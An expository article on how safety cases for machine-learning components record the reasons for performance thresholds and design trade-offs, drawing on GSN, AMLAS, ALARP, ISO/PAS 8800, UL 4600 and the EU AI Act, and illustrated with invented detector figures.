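# Documenting the reasons for safety thresholds and design trade-offs in machine-learning safety cases

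## What a safety case is and which decisions it has to explain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Developers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars, usually before a major decision such as whether to put the system into service. A reviewer checks the argument, and a regulator or a company's board acts on it. Where part of the system learns its behaviour from data, much of the argument depends on numbers, such as how many pedestrians a detector may miss or how confident it must be before the vehicle brakes. Somebody accepted each of those numbers, and usually accepted some disadvantage with it. The rationale is the record of why they did so, including the options, the criteria, the assumptions and who accepted the result.

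*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set the main claim, for instance that a certain risk stays below a stated level. The arguments break that claim into smaller ones, evidence such as test results supports the smallest, and the scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing, so a developer who has followed every item on a list of good practices still has to explain why that makes this system safe enough.

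Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had cast doubt on the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues concede that, despite the popularity of safety cases, there is little empirical evidence that they work. Critics also complain of false assurance, because an adequate safety case is hard to write and review.

### How the notations record a reason

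Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed one common notation, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC, 2021). The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used it at the consultancy Adelard for a set of machine-learning argument templates.

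A hypothetical company wants to run an automatic shuttle inside a bus depot. A camera-based detector makes the shuttle brake for pedestrians, and the company has decided to accept a miss rate of 2% for the detector.

| What the author wants to record | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| "The detector is safe enough for the depot" | Goal | Claim |
| "It misses no more than 2% of pedestrians in the shuttle's path" | Supporting goal | Sub-claim |
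| How the 2% claim supports the claim above it | Strategy | Argument |
| The test report | Solution | Evidence |
| "The test recordings are typical of the depot" | Assumption, an oval marked A | Claim asserted without justification |
| "2% is low enough, because a laser scanner catches most people the camera misses" | Justification, an oval marked J | Side claim attached to the argument |

The last two rows differ in both meaning and scope. In GSN, an assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that applies to the whole argument beneath the point where the author attaches it. A justification is a "statement of rationale" that applies only to the element it is attached to. If the 2% appears again elsewhere in the diagram, readers won't see the reason for it there unless the author attaches the justification again.

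A GSN justification also usually has no further support. SCSC maps GSN onto a metamodel shared with other notations, in which an assumption becomes a claim marked "assumed" and a justification becomes a claim marked "axiomatic". The CAE side claim, by contrast, is an ordinary claim and needs its own support, which here might be test results for the laser scanner. Bloomfield and colleagues say that they often leave side claims out of an outline for brevity, though a real case would need them.

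An example in SCSC's own teaching material shows how a safety case can leave the choice of levels unexplained. A sample diagram gives a primary protection system safety integrity level 4 and a secondary one level 2 (the levels grade how dependable a safety function has to be). SCSC remarks that a reader could reasonably ask whether anyone had shown that those levels suit the hazards. Elsewhere in the same introduction, the sample justification is that a domain standard permits apportioning levels. This justifies the method but doesn't explain why the two systems were given levels 4 and 2.

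### Four numbers that people call a threshold

The 2% figure is a performance requirement, which is a measurable limit on the learned component. Engineers call it a "threshold", but they also use that word for three other numbers that must be justified in quite different ways.

A risk target is the highest frequency or probability of a harmful event that is acceptable for the whole system. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat risk as unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. The reasons for choosing this figure have to come from law, from comparison with risks that people already bear, or from an openly argued judgement, because no test of the software can show that the figure is right.

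The reasons for a component's performance requirement depend on the rest of the system. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, point out that a component's failure need not become a hazard, since other measures, such as combining several sources of information, may catch it. In the depot, the reason for the 2% depends on the laser scanner. Without the scanner, that reason would no longer hold, even if the detector performed exactly as before.

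An operating threshold is a value the running system uses, such as the confidence score above which it counts an object as a pedestrian. Lowering that score produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so the rationale for the threshold has to address both.

Finally, a test criterion is the rule for scoring a single output as right or wrong. Testers commonly score detectors that draw boxes around people by overlap, which is the area the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Raising the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.75 turns some loose boxes from passes into misses, which increases the reported miss rate without changing how the shuttle drives. The right criterion depends on the task, since a vehicle that stops for anyone ahead can use looser boxes than one that steers around people.

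A note that "the threshold is 0.5" could thus mean the confidence score or the overlap, and a good reason for one is no reason at all for the other. (Developers of general AI models have added the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Buhl and colleagues want the choice of those levels justified too.)

### One detector at two settings

Suppose the company tests the depot detector at two confidence settings, using 1,000 recorded situations with a pedestrian in the path and 10,000 with a clear path. All the figures are invented.

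| Confidence needed to brake | Pedestrians missed, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 20 |

An engineer who chooses by overall accuracy will pick 0.6, which is right 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the alternative. In doing so, the engineer also decides, probably without noticing, that hitting a person is no worse than braking unnecessarily.

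Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 avoids 20 misses and adds 180 false alarms, or nine false alarms for each miss avoided. In a depot, where the vehicle moves at walking pace, nine needless stops seem well worth accepting to avoid one miss. On a motorway, there are perhaps 10,000 clear situations for every one with a pedestrian. For the same 1,000 pedestrians, the same detector would therefore meet ten million clear situations and produce 200,000 false alarms at 0.3, compared with 20,000 at 0.6. That is 9,000 extra false alarms for each miss avoided, and each false alarm makes the vehicle stop hard in front of fast traffic.

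In general, let *M* be the harm of a miss, *F* the harm of a false alarm, and *r* the number of clear situations for each one with a pedestrian. The lower setting does less harm overall when

0.02 × *M* > 0.018 × *r* × *F*, that is, when *M*/*F* > 0.9*r*.

The differences between the two settings, 0.02 and 0.018, come from the tests. The value of *r* depends on where the vehicle will work, and *M* and *F* are judgements about harm. (This crude formula ignores, for example, staff who get tired of false alarms and switch the system off.) Two careful engineers with the same test report can choose different settings, and a reviewer who has only the report cannot tell whether either was wrong.

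The company's 2% requirement rules out the 0.6 setting, which misses 3%. But choosing the requirement takes the same judgement about harms as choosing the setting directly, so the reviewer needs the reason for the 2%.

### ALARP: explaining what was not done

British safety law has long made people account for such choices. Many of its duties require them to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reads the judgment to mean that a duty-holder may refuse a safety measure as too burdensome only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

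*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, summarises the ALARP test as two questions: what more could be done to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it be done? Answering the second requires a list of rejected measures. No law requires a separate ALARP document, but ONR expects the safety case to include the evidence in writing. A duty-holder without it would have difficulty defending itself in court, because Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

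HSE disregards whether a particular firm can afford a measure. Where several options pass the test, it expects the firm to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is significantly cheaper. How gross the disproportion must be is open to argument, but HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives a rough scale for major hazards. Inspectors divide the cost of preventing one death by the value placed on preventing it, about £1 million. Close to the limit of tolerable risk, the ratio must be at least 10 before a firm may reject the measure. Where the risk is already close to broadly acceptable, a ratio of 1 or 2 may be enough. A firm would therefore have to adopt a measure costing £5 million per death prevented in the first situation, but might reasonably decline it in the second.

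A safety measure can also create risk. ONR gives spurious activation as an example, which includes false braking. If a measure shifts risk onto other people, HSE wants that risk weighed against the measure's benefit if the hazard is the same, or controlled separately if the hazard is new. The rationale for the depot shuttle would therefore have to cover the lower confidence setting, a lower top speed, a second camera and more training data, and give a reason for each option the company rejected. It would also have to address the risk of needless stops throwing passengers forward.

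A detector could be the best that anyone can reasonably build and still miss far too many people. Kläs and colleagues therefore split the argument into two separate branches. One shows that the component meets a fixed numerical target, and the other shows that its developers removed faults as far as was reasonably practicable.

### Where the number came from

A reviewer also needs to know what kind of justification a number has, because each kind fails in its own way.

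Some numbers can be calculated from a risk target. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a detector whose probability of missing a stop sign, without warning the rest of the vehicle, must be below 0.002. They test it on 100,000 images that contain stop signs. A miss rate of 0.002 would produce about 200 misses on average, but a worse detector could do as well by chance, so they require fewer than 149 for 99.99% confidence. Anyone can repeat that calculation, but the 0.002 is harder to defend, and in their example they simply assume it. In a real project it would be derived from the target for the whole stopping function using a fault tree, which traces a harmful event back to the failures that could cause it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use fault trees in the same way in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They propose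 checking the top-level risk against existing systems or human performance, but admit that nobody has a generic answer yet.

Other numbers come from earlier work. Regulators accept this within limits. ONR allows duty-holders to rely on "relevant good practice", but stresses the word "relevant" and says that in new or unusual circumstances such practice is usually only a starting point. HSE warns that even a practice universal in an industry may not be good practice. The record should therefore name the source of the number and explain why the circumstances there match those of the current system. A confidence setting left at a software library's default is the weakest example of a borrowed number, and probably a common one.

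Operating thresholds usually come from tuning on data, which means trying many values and keeping the one with the best score. This method is less objective than it can look because the score depends on the weight given to each kind of error and on the mix of situations in the data, as the depot example shows. A record of a tuned value needs the dataset, the model version, the score and a reason for using that score.

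Some numbers are cautious because evidence is missing. Kläs and colleagues consider a vehicle that leaves the conditions it was tested for, for instance by crossing from Germany into France. Nobody can test representatively for everything outside the scope, so they assume that the detector always fails there. If *q* is the probability of being out of scope and *p* is the failure rate within it, the total failure rate is at most *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*. With *q* at 0.0005, the permitted failure rate within scope drops from 0.002 to about 0.0015, because a quarter of the allowance is reserved for untested conditions. Similarly, where uncertainty is large, HSE expects firms to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face. The record should state what evidence was missing, so that someone can revisit the number when it arrives. It should also state in which direction the number is cautious, since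 a low confidence threshold, for example, reduces missed pedestrians but increases false alarms.

The numbers in real safety cases often come from a mix of sources. The 0.0005 in the stop-sign example is based partly on fleet data and partly on expert opinion, yet the calculation that uses it looks exact.

### Why learned components lose their reasons

In conventional software, an engineer who arrives years later can usually find the line of code that decides when the vehicle brakes, often with a comment or a requirement number beside it. Training a neural network instead spreads its behaviour over thousands or millions of numerical weights. An engineer cannot tell from reading them that the detector tends to overlook people in wheelchairs, or whether anyone knew this and accepted it.

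Anyone can read the confidence setting in the configuration file, but the effect of 0.3 depends on the trained model. If engineers retrain the detector on new images, its scores may shift, and at the same setting it might miss 40 pedestrians in 1,000 instead of 10 (these figures are also invented). The recorded reason for the setting, that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, would then be false, but the configuration file would look the same.

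The reasons for a safety limit can stop applying even if the model isn't retrained. Kläs and colleagues model the probability of being out of scope as rising over time, as signs get new designs and new kinds of vehicle appear, so a limit calculated for one date is too generous for a later one. The reasons for choosing the training data are even easier to lose, because nothing in the finished model shows which images were left out. AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component, addresses this by requiring developers to justify and document any gap between the data they required and the data they obtained.

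## The records the AMLAS method asks for

AMLAS applies mainly to components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which a team carries out alongside development and may repeat many times. It lists 34 artefacts, the files, datasets and models that the stages use or produce. Twelve of these are either GSN templates for safety arguments or the arguments developers build from them. Most of the others contain descriptions, data or results, so a reviewer looking for reasons needs to check only a few files.

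| Stage | What developers must leave on file | Where the reasons go |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements, descriptions of the system and its surroundings, requirements allocated to the component | Scoping argument |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model | Validation results, justifications in the argument |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, data validation results | Data requirements justification report, data generation log |
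| 4. Learning | The model, internal test results | Model development log |
| 5. Verification | Verification results | Verification log |
| 6. Deployment | Operational scenarios, integration test results | Erroneous behaviour log |

AMLAS marks requirements with "shall", while text headed "Note" or "Example" only clarifies. Much of what Hawkins and colleagues write about thresholds and trade-offs is in notes and examples, so those passages don't require a reason to be recorded.

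### Scoping and safety requirements

In the first stage, developers work out which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, given what the rest of the system can do. For the depot shuttle, the laser scanner would first appear at this stage. The risk target must already exist, and a note lists possible sources, such as an existing system, a standard or the views of experts and users. The argument template includes the assumption that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to prove.

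In the second stage, developers must turn these requirements into measurable limits on performance and on robustness, which is how well the model handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. They must then check, usually through expert review or simulation, that a component within those limits would do what the system needs, and file the results.

These validation results are the closest thing in AMLAS to a recorded reason for a performance requirement, but they can contain little detail. For example, "Three experts reviewed the 2% miss rate and accepted it" would record the result but not what the experts compared it with. The stage is supposed to end in "a clear justification for the ML safety requirements", including the trade-offs. The template has a place to explain how developers translated the system's requirements into measurable ones and another to justify how they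 validated them, but no file is specifically for explaining why the limit is 2% and not 1%.

Hawkins and colleagues give no reason for the thresholds in two of the guidance's own examples. One requires a component to identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93", and the other allows an error of 5 pixels in locating a feature. A figure of 93% also appears in SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system with a public safety case. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, as it was in the depot. In notes to the same stage, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

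### Data

AMLAS is stricter about data. Developers must specify data requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They must also justify, in a report, why data meeting those requirements would be sufficient to train a model that meets its safety requirements. They must record their decisions about collecting, processing and augmenting the data in the data generation log. The validation results include their reasons for accepting any shortfall.

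Some of these justifications are simple. A team cannot practically collect recordings of small children running in front of fast cars, so it should explain in the file why the data are sufficient without them. Others need analysis. If many hospital records lack a blood pressure reading, a team might estimate the missing values from age, and it should explain in its log that age and blood pressure correlate in the data.

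Hawkins and colleagues also describe a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. They argue that the developers should have specified a gender balance, because hospitals would use the model for women too. Anyone writing a justification report would at least have had to defend leaving that requirement out.

Complete coverage is rarely possible. With 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations to photograph. AMLAS allows gaps, but developers should identify them during validation and explain why they do not matter. This gives reviewers specific claims to dispute, unlike a general statement that the data were "representative".

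### The model development log

AMLAS sets its strongest requirement to give reasons in the fourth stage. The log "shall document and justify all key decisions made during the learning process", down to the choice of software tools, and explain how those decisions affect performance or robustness. Developers must also record why they chose the type of model, and their reasons may draw on expert knowledge or earlier practice. For example, decision trees may suit medical predictions based on a few variables because clinicians can follow how the model reached its answer. Deep neural networks may suit video because they can extract features from images.

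The rationale for a training method can be brief. In one sample entry, developers stop training once the model's error has stayed within a small margin for ten iterations. They do this to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data and then performs badly on new data. The entry gives a good reason for stopping early but doesn't explain why the developers chose ten iterations.

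AMLAS gives less guidance on trade-offs. Its guidance includes a note that "it is not only the performance of the model that matters" and mentions trade-offs between performance and hardware cost, performance and robustness, and sensitivity (the share of real cases found) and specificity (the share of harmless cases correctly dismissed). A team that added many dark and blurred images to the depot detector's training data, for instance, might find that it missed fewer people at night and slightly more by day. Under the general duty to justify key decisions, the log should explain why the team accepted that exchange, but no sample entry shows a team giving up some performance to gain robustness.

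The sample entry for an operating threshold has a more serious weakness. It records that developers set the threshold to *x* to keep false positives in the development data below *y*, but it gives no reason for choosing *y* and leaves out missed detections. For the depot, the entry might read "confidence set to 0.6 to keep false alarms below 50 in 10,000". That would be true, but readers would not learn that a setting of 0.3 would have cut missed pedestrians from 30 to 10.

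In a fuller example from eye medicine, a model sorts patients by how urgently they need a referral. A curve shows how its hit rate and false-alarm rate change as the threshold for "urgent" moves, and a star marks the threshold with "balanced performance". Eight specialists classified the same cases, and one of them called urgent cases routine 20 times, compared with 13 for the model. This comparison supports accepting the model, but it does not explain the choice of threshold, which depends on how many unnecessary referrals are worth accepting to catch one more urgent case.

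### Verification and deployment

People who did not develop the model should verify it, using data that the developers have never seen. In their log, they must explain how they kept the data separate and should give the rationale for each test, with its bounds and parameters where appropriate. If they use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has some property, they must also justify that the property represents the safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a result holds when no pixel changes by more than 0.06. A user learns very little from this about how the model performs in rain.

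In the last stage, developers use the erroneous behaviour log to record the errors they expect from the model and the bad inputs it may receive, so that designers can decide how the system should respond. The log is mostly a list of faults, but some reasons depend on it. For example, the depot company relies on the laser scanner to justify its 2%. If the log showed that the camera tends to miss people lying on the ground, a reviewer could ask whether the scanner detects them.

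Another example in the guidance shows why the log needs detail. A pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate, and the system compensates for errors in single frames by taking the majority result over several. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if a person's clothing causes the detector to miss them in every frame, the majority vote will miss them too. The case for accepting 80% therefore depends on how errors in successive frames are related, a point that Hawkins and colleagues do not mention.

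### The stop-sign example

The fullest test of the method is a worked example by some of its creators. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies all six stages to a hypothetical car. The car's detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path. It must falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

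The text describes where the 95% and the 80 metres come from. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They use that limit and the number of signs the car will meet to calculate the permitted chance of missing any one sign. They then work out how many frames must contain a detection, based on the camera's frame rate and the car's rules for deciding that a sign is real. The distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions.

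This chain of reasons is traceable, but Paterson and colleagues do not give the values used in it, so a reader can't repeat the calculation. Suppose the camera records 30 frames a second and the car approaches at 30 mph. It will record about 180 frames over the last 80 metres, and the detector is allowed to miss the sign in nine of them. Nine scattered misses would probably be harmless. But if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame also scores 95%. A false detection in 1% of frames would mean one about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the car ignores isolated detections. The justification for both numbers therefore has to cover the car's decision rules as well as the detector.

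The next step combines the three requirements into a single performance requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. To calculate mAP, testers lower the confidence setting step by step and record the share of real signs the detector finds and the share of its detections that are correct. They average the second share over the full range of the first, then over the object classes. The test criterion is again box overlap.

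Here AMLAS does require a reason for the number. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy all three of the original requirements. An mAP of 0.90 is not enough on its own. A detector could find the sign in 90% of frames, never raise a false alarm, and miss the sign in the remaining 10% at every confidence setting. It would score 0.90 and pass, but it could never reach 95%. Because mAP covers every confidence setting, it also gives no reason for choosing the one the car will use.

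The proposed check on the distance requirement also has a problem. It is meant to show that a box overlap too poor for the mAP limit also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. As worded, this would show that the mAP limit is not needlessly strict. A safety argument needs the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out would fail the overlap test.

To choose between models that pass, developers in the example plot them by missed signs and false detections, discard any model that another beats on both, and pick from the rest by considering how each kind of error would affect the car. They then record the justification in the model development log. This is much closer to a usable record of a trade-off than the threshold entry in the 2021 guidance.

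The fog example is less convincing. Its stated aim is to show that the detector spots signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver, but the illustrative test measures how much artificial fog brings the mAP below 0.90 and includes no human result for comparison.

### What AMLAS leaves open

A fair criticism of AMLAS is that it gives high-level guidance without explaining how to write requirements that others can trace. Developers learn that a hazard must connect to a measurable requirement, but not how to write that requirement so that a reviewer can trace a threshold of 0.90 back to an acceptable number of missed signs. Paterson and colleagues count the emphasis on traceability among the method's strengths. Their open questions include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective. The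 cross-references are also hard to maintain by hand. The first version of the guidance labels the selected model M, a letter already assigned to the data requirements justification report.

The files have changed since 2021. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) follows version 1.1 of the guidance, and the 2025 article has 36 artefacts. In the article, a deployment assumptions log replaces the erroneous behaviour log. The new log covers the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs, which helps when a change around the model means a recorded reason no longer holds. For example, software for a small on-board computer may store the model's weights less precisely, so developers have to retest whether the original requirements still hold. The disadvantage is that expected errors no longer have their own file.

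NHS Digital's healthcare supplement to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), warns that a high score may conceal failures on rare conditions if the dataset contains few cases of them. It tells manufacturers to justify why a metric suits clinical and patient safety, including the balance of sensitivity and specificity, and recommends that clinicians help write the safety requirements. This comes closer than the original guidance to asking why a trade-off is acceptable. But the supplement treats the choice of metric as a "general consideration" and doesn't specify which file should contain the justification. It is more definite about data drift, a change between the training data and the data in live use. Developers must set a requirement for drift in the second stage and satisfy it at deployment.

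### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

The specification ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies the edition available in January 2025 to the stop-sign detector. Developers must trace each refined safety requirement to its origin, which may be a requirement on the component, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. They must also explain why the refined requirements are reasonable and why the chosen AI technology can meet them. Finally, they must trace data requirements to the safety requirements and report any part of the input space where the component falls short.

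This is firmer than the second stage of AMLAS, where the duty to justify a particular limit is mostly implied. The use case shows that a firmer duty doesn't guarantee a better reason. Hawkins uses the same 0.90 and the same reversed check on distance. He also proposes plotting the candidates' mAP to find the best trade-off between misses and false alarms, but mAP is a single score and can't show how a model trades one for the other.

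A careful reviewer would also be troubled by the data coverage and the limit on false detections. The data must cover every viable combination of six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, and the listed levels give 1,728 combinations. Covering them for all 43 classes of sign would take 74,304 examples, but the original dataset has about 52,000 images. Hawkins describes adding synthetic images to make up for a lack of heavy rain, but does not explain why the other gaps, probably many, are acceptable. The limit on false detections has become ambiguous. It says the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The 99% could be how often the detector must avoid false detections, which is a performance requirement, or how confident a false detection may be, which sounds like an operating threshold.

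UL 4600 is a standard for assessing the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The most recent edition is the third, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023). Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment. The independent assessor may be an employee of the developer.

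An assessor would therefore need access to the whole argument and be able to trace its claims to their evidence. The assessor should then notice if the reason for the 0.90 is missing. But it is mainly the team's own experts who judge whether the reason is good, and they may have chosen the number. Outsiders learn even less, because the assessment report states how far the developer has met the standard and doesn't have to disclose what is in the safety case.

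Koopman was writing about the first edition. In the second edition, of March 2022, UL revised the provisions on external and independent assessment and on self-audit and self-assessment, so the exact division of work may have changed. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, by ULSE, which now publishes the standard, still describes conformance as involving both self-assessment and independent assessment. The standard's scope describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and UL expects design teams to add whatever their vehicle and its operating conditions require. An assessor who finds an entry under every listed item therefore still has to consider whether the list omits anything relevant to that vehicle.

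## The European Union's AI Act: design reasons as a legal record

Most developers follow AMLAS or UL 4600 by choice. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes some of the same records a legal requirement. Its most demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, biometric identification and many medical devices. A provider, usually the developer, must draw up technical documentation before selling such a system or putting it into service, and must keep the documentation up to date. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this.

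### What the provider must explain

The minimum contents run to nine points, which appear on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. Most of the reasons belong under point 2(b), where the provider must describe:

- "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", with any assumptions about the people the system is meant for
- the main choices about how it classifies
- the goal it was built to optimise, and how much each parameter matters
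- what output to expect from it, and how good that output should be
- decisions about any trade-off in the technical means of meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation and record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Read literally, the list requires a rationale for key design choices, but for trade-offs it requires only the decisions. A trade-off is often a key design choice too, so a reviewer could fairly demand the reasons for it. But a provider who wanted to write as little as possible might record only the decision.

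The eye-referral model in the AMLAS guidance, with its threshold marked "balanced performance", shows how much a record of only the objective and the decision could leave out. Suppose a lower threshold would find 20 more of every 1,000 urgent cases but send 300 more of every 10,000 non-urgent patients to a specialist (invented figures). "We optimised for balanced performance and kept the higher threshold" covers both, but a clinician would also want to know that the provider had accepted missing 20 urgent cases to avoid 300 needless appointments, and why. There might be a good reason, for instance that longer queues would delay urgent patients too.

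The trade-off item is also narrow. It covers trading accuracy for robustness, because the Act requires both. Trading accuracy for cheaper hardware or fewer customer complaints would probably be covered only if it counted as a key design choice.

Other points in Annex IV help a reviewer test the reasons. The provider must report accuracy for the specific groups on whom the system will be used, so the developers of the kidney-failure model trained mostly on men would have to give a figure for women. The provider must also describe relevant changes over the system's life, and the people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Apart from the declaration of conformity, which covers the whole system, Annex IV doesn't require anyone to sign the decision to accept a particular threshold.

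### Thresholds and acceptable risk

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system. According to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and control those they cannot eliminate. They must also ensure that the remaining risk, from each hazard and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't set a numerical limit or specify who decides what is acceptable, so the provider makes the first judgement.

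The Act's phrase "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost, so read literally it would be stricter than the British ALARP test, which takes cost into account. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk through precaution, proportionality and ALARP. Under that interpretation, a provider would be wise to list which safety measures it rejected and why, as British duty-holders do. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the risk management system but doesn't mention rejected measures.

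Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand, according to the consultancy Advisori's summary of Article 9. This stops a team from choosing a limit after seeing what its model can achieve. The European Commission's *Article 15* page then requires providers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which they must supply to deployers under Article 13. A hospital that buys the eye-referral model would therefore learn its accuracy, but not necessarily why the provider thought that accuracy was good enough.

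The duties apply unevenly to the different numbers that people call thresholds.

| Number | Closest duty in the Act | What the provider could leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Risk target | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable"; description of the risk management system | Why that level is acceptable, or whether there is a numerical target at all |
| Performance requirement | Thresholds set before testing; declared accuracy | Why the limit is 2% and not 1% |
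| Operating threshold | Rationale for key design choices; what the system optimises for | The whole choice, if the provider doesn't treat it as "key" |
| Test criterion | Description of why the performance metrics are appropriate | Little, if the provider treats the scoring rule as part of the metric |

The performance requirement is the row that Annex IV covers least well. Point 4 requires a description of "the appropriateness of the performance metrics", but no point requires the same for the values those metrics must reach. A provider could explain in detail why it counts missed cases and write nothing about how many it is willing to miss. An authority could still argue, probably correctly, that the limit is a key design choice, but Annex IV contains no explicit instruction to record the reason for it.

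### Documentation without an argument

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), from two German federal agencies and a Fraunhofer research institute, make a more basic objection in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, which is about industrial machinery. They point out that neither the AI Act nor the EU's Machinery Regulation justifies the assumption that its requirements are complete, and that no structured argument explains why a product that meets them is safe. A provider can therefore fill in all nine points of Annex IV without explaining how the test results, the design choices and the judgement of acceptable risk fit together, which a developer has to do in a safety case.

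The Act requires the file to "demonstrate" compliance, which a strict authority could read as a demand for an argument. Whether an argument is needed depends on what compliance means for residual risk. If it means only that somebody judged the risk acceptable, a dated record of the judgement is enough. But if the judgement has to be sound, the provider needs to give reasons that could persuade a sceptic. The second reading seems much better, because under the first a provider could comply by approving any risk it liked.

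Wolny and colleagues suggest safety cases as the missing link, but concede that they would not settle the matter. Researchers disagree about how to structure the argument. One problem found in applying AMLAS is that a claim of "sufficient" safety rests on claims about "sufficient" data quality and a "sufficiently" correct model, and how good the data must be depends on how good the model is. Developers who follow the available guidance also cannot be sure that an outside assessor will accept the result. Safety cases are still rare in machinery.

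### Who reads the file

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, the provider checks its own system and documentation under a procedure called internal control. Often, then, nobody outside the provider reads the documentation before launch. The main exception is biometric systems, which a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, may have to assess. Even for biometrics, a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may choose internal control.

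AI in a product such as a medical device follows the assessment procedure in that product's law, which often involves a notified body. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, allows a manufacturer to still use a procedure without an outside assessor where the product law offers one, provided the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amendment also sorts notified bodies by technology, with separate codes for systems that process data such as images, text or audio. A body designated to assess image systems should therefore understand what a confidence threshold does.

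National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can demand the file later. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through these authorities where their work requires it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises many systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. Its inspectors may ask staff to explain documents orally and may record the answers, which could fill gaps in a thin file if someone who remembers the decision still works at the company. The Office can also order a company to retain documents, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

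Providers must keep the documentation for ten years from the date the system goes on the market or into service, according to a guide to the Act by the software vendor Openlayer. Many engineers do not stay in one job that long, so a written reason matters most towards the end of the period.

If a buyer adapts an AI system and so becomes its legal provider, the original provider must give the buyer sufficient technical documentation and disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the buyer could inherit a confidence setting of 0.6 with no record of what it was for.

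### Vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Road vehicles and aircraft fall almost entirely outside these duties because the laws that govern them are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under the amended Article 2, little of the Act applies to high-risk AI in Section B products beyond the rule for classifying systems, a provision on real-world testing and the articles that amend other laws. Article 11 and Annex IV therefore do not apply to such systems.

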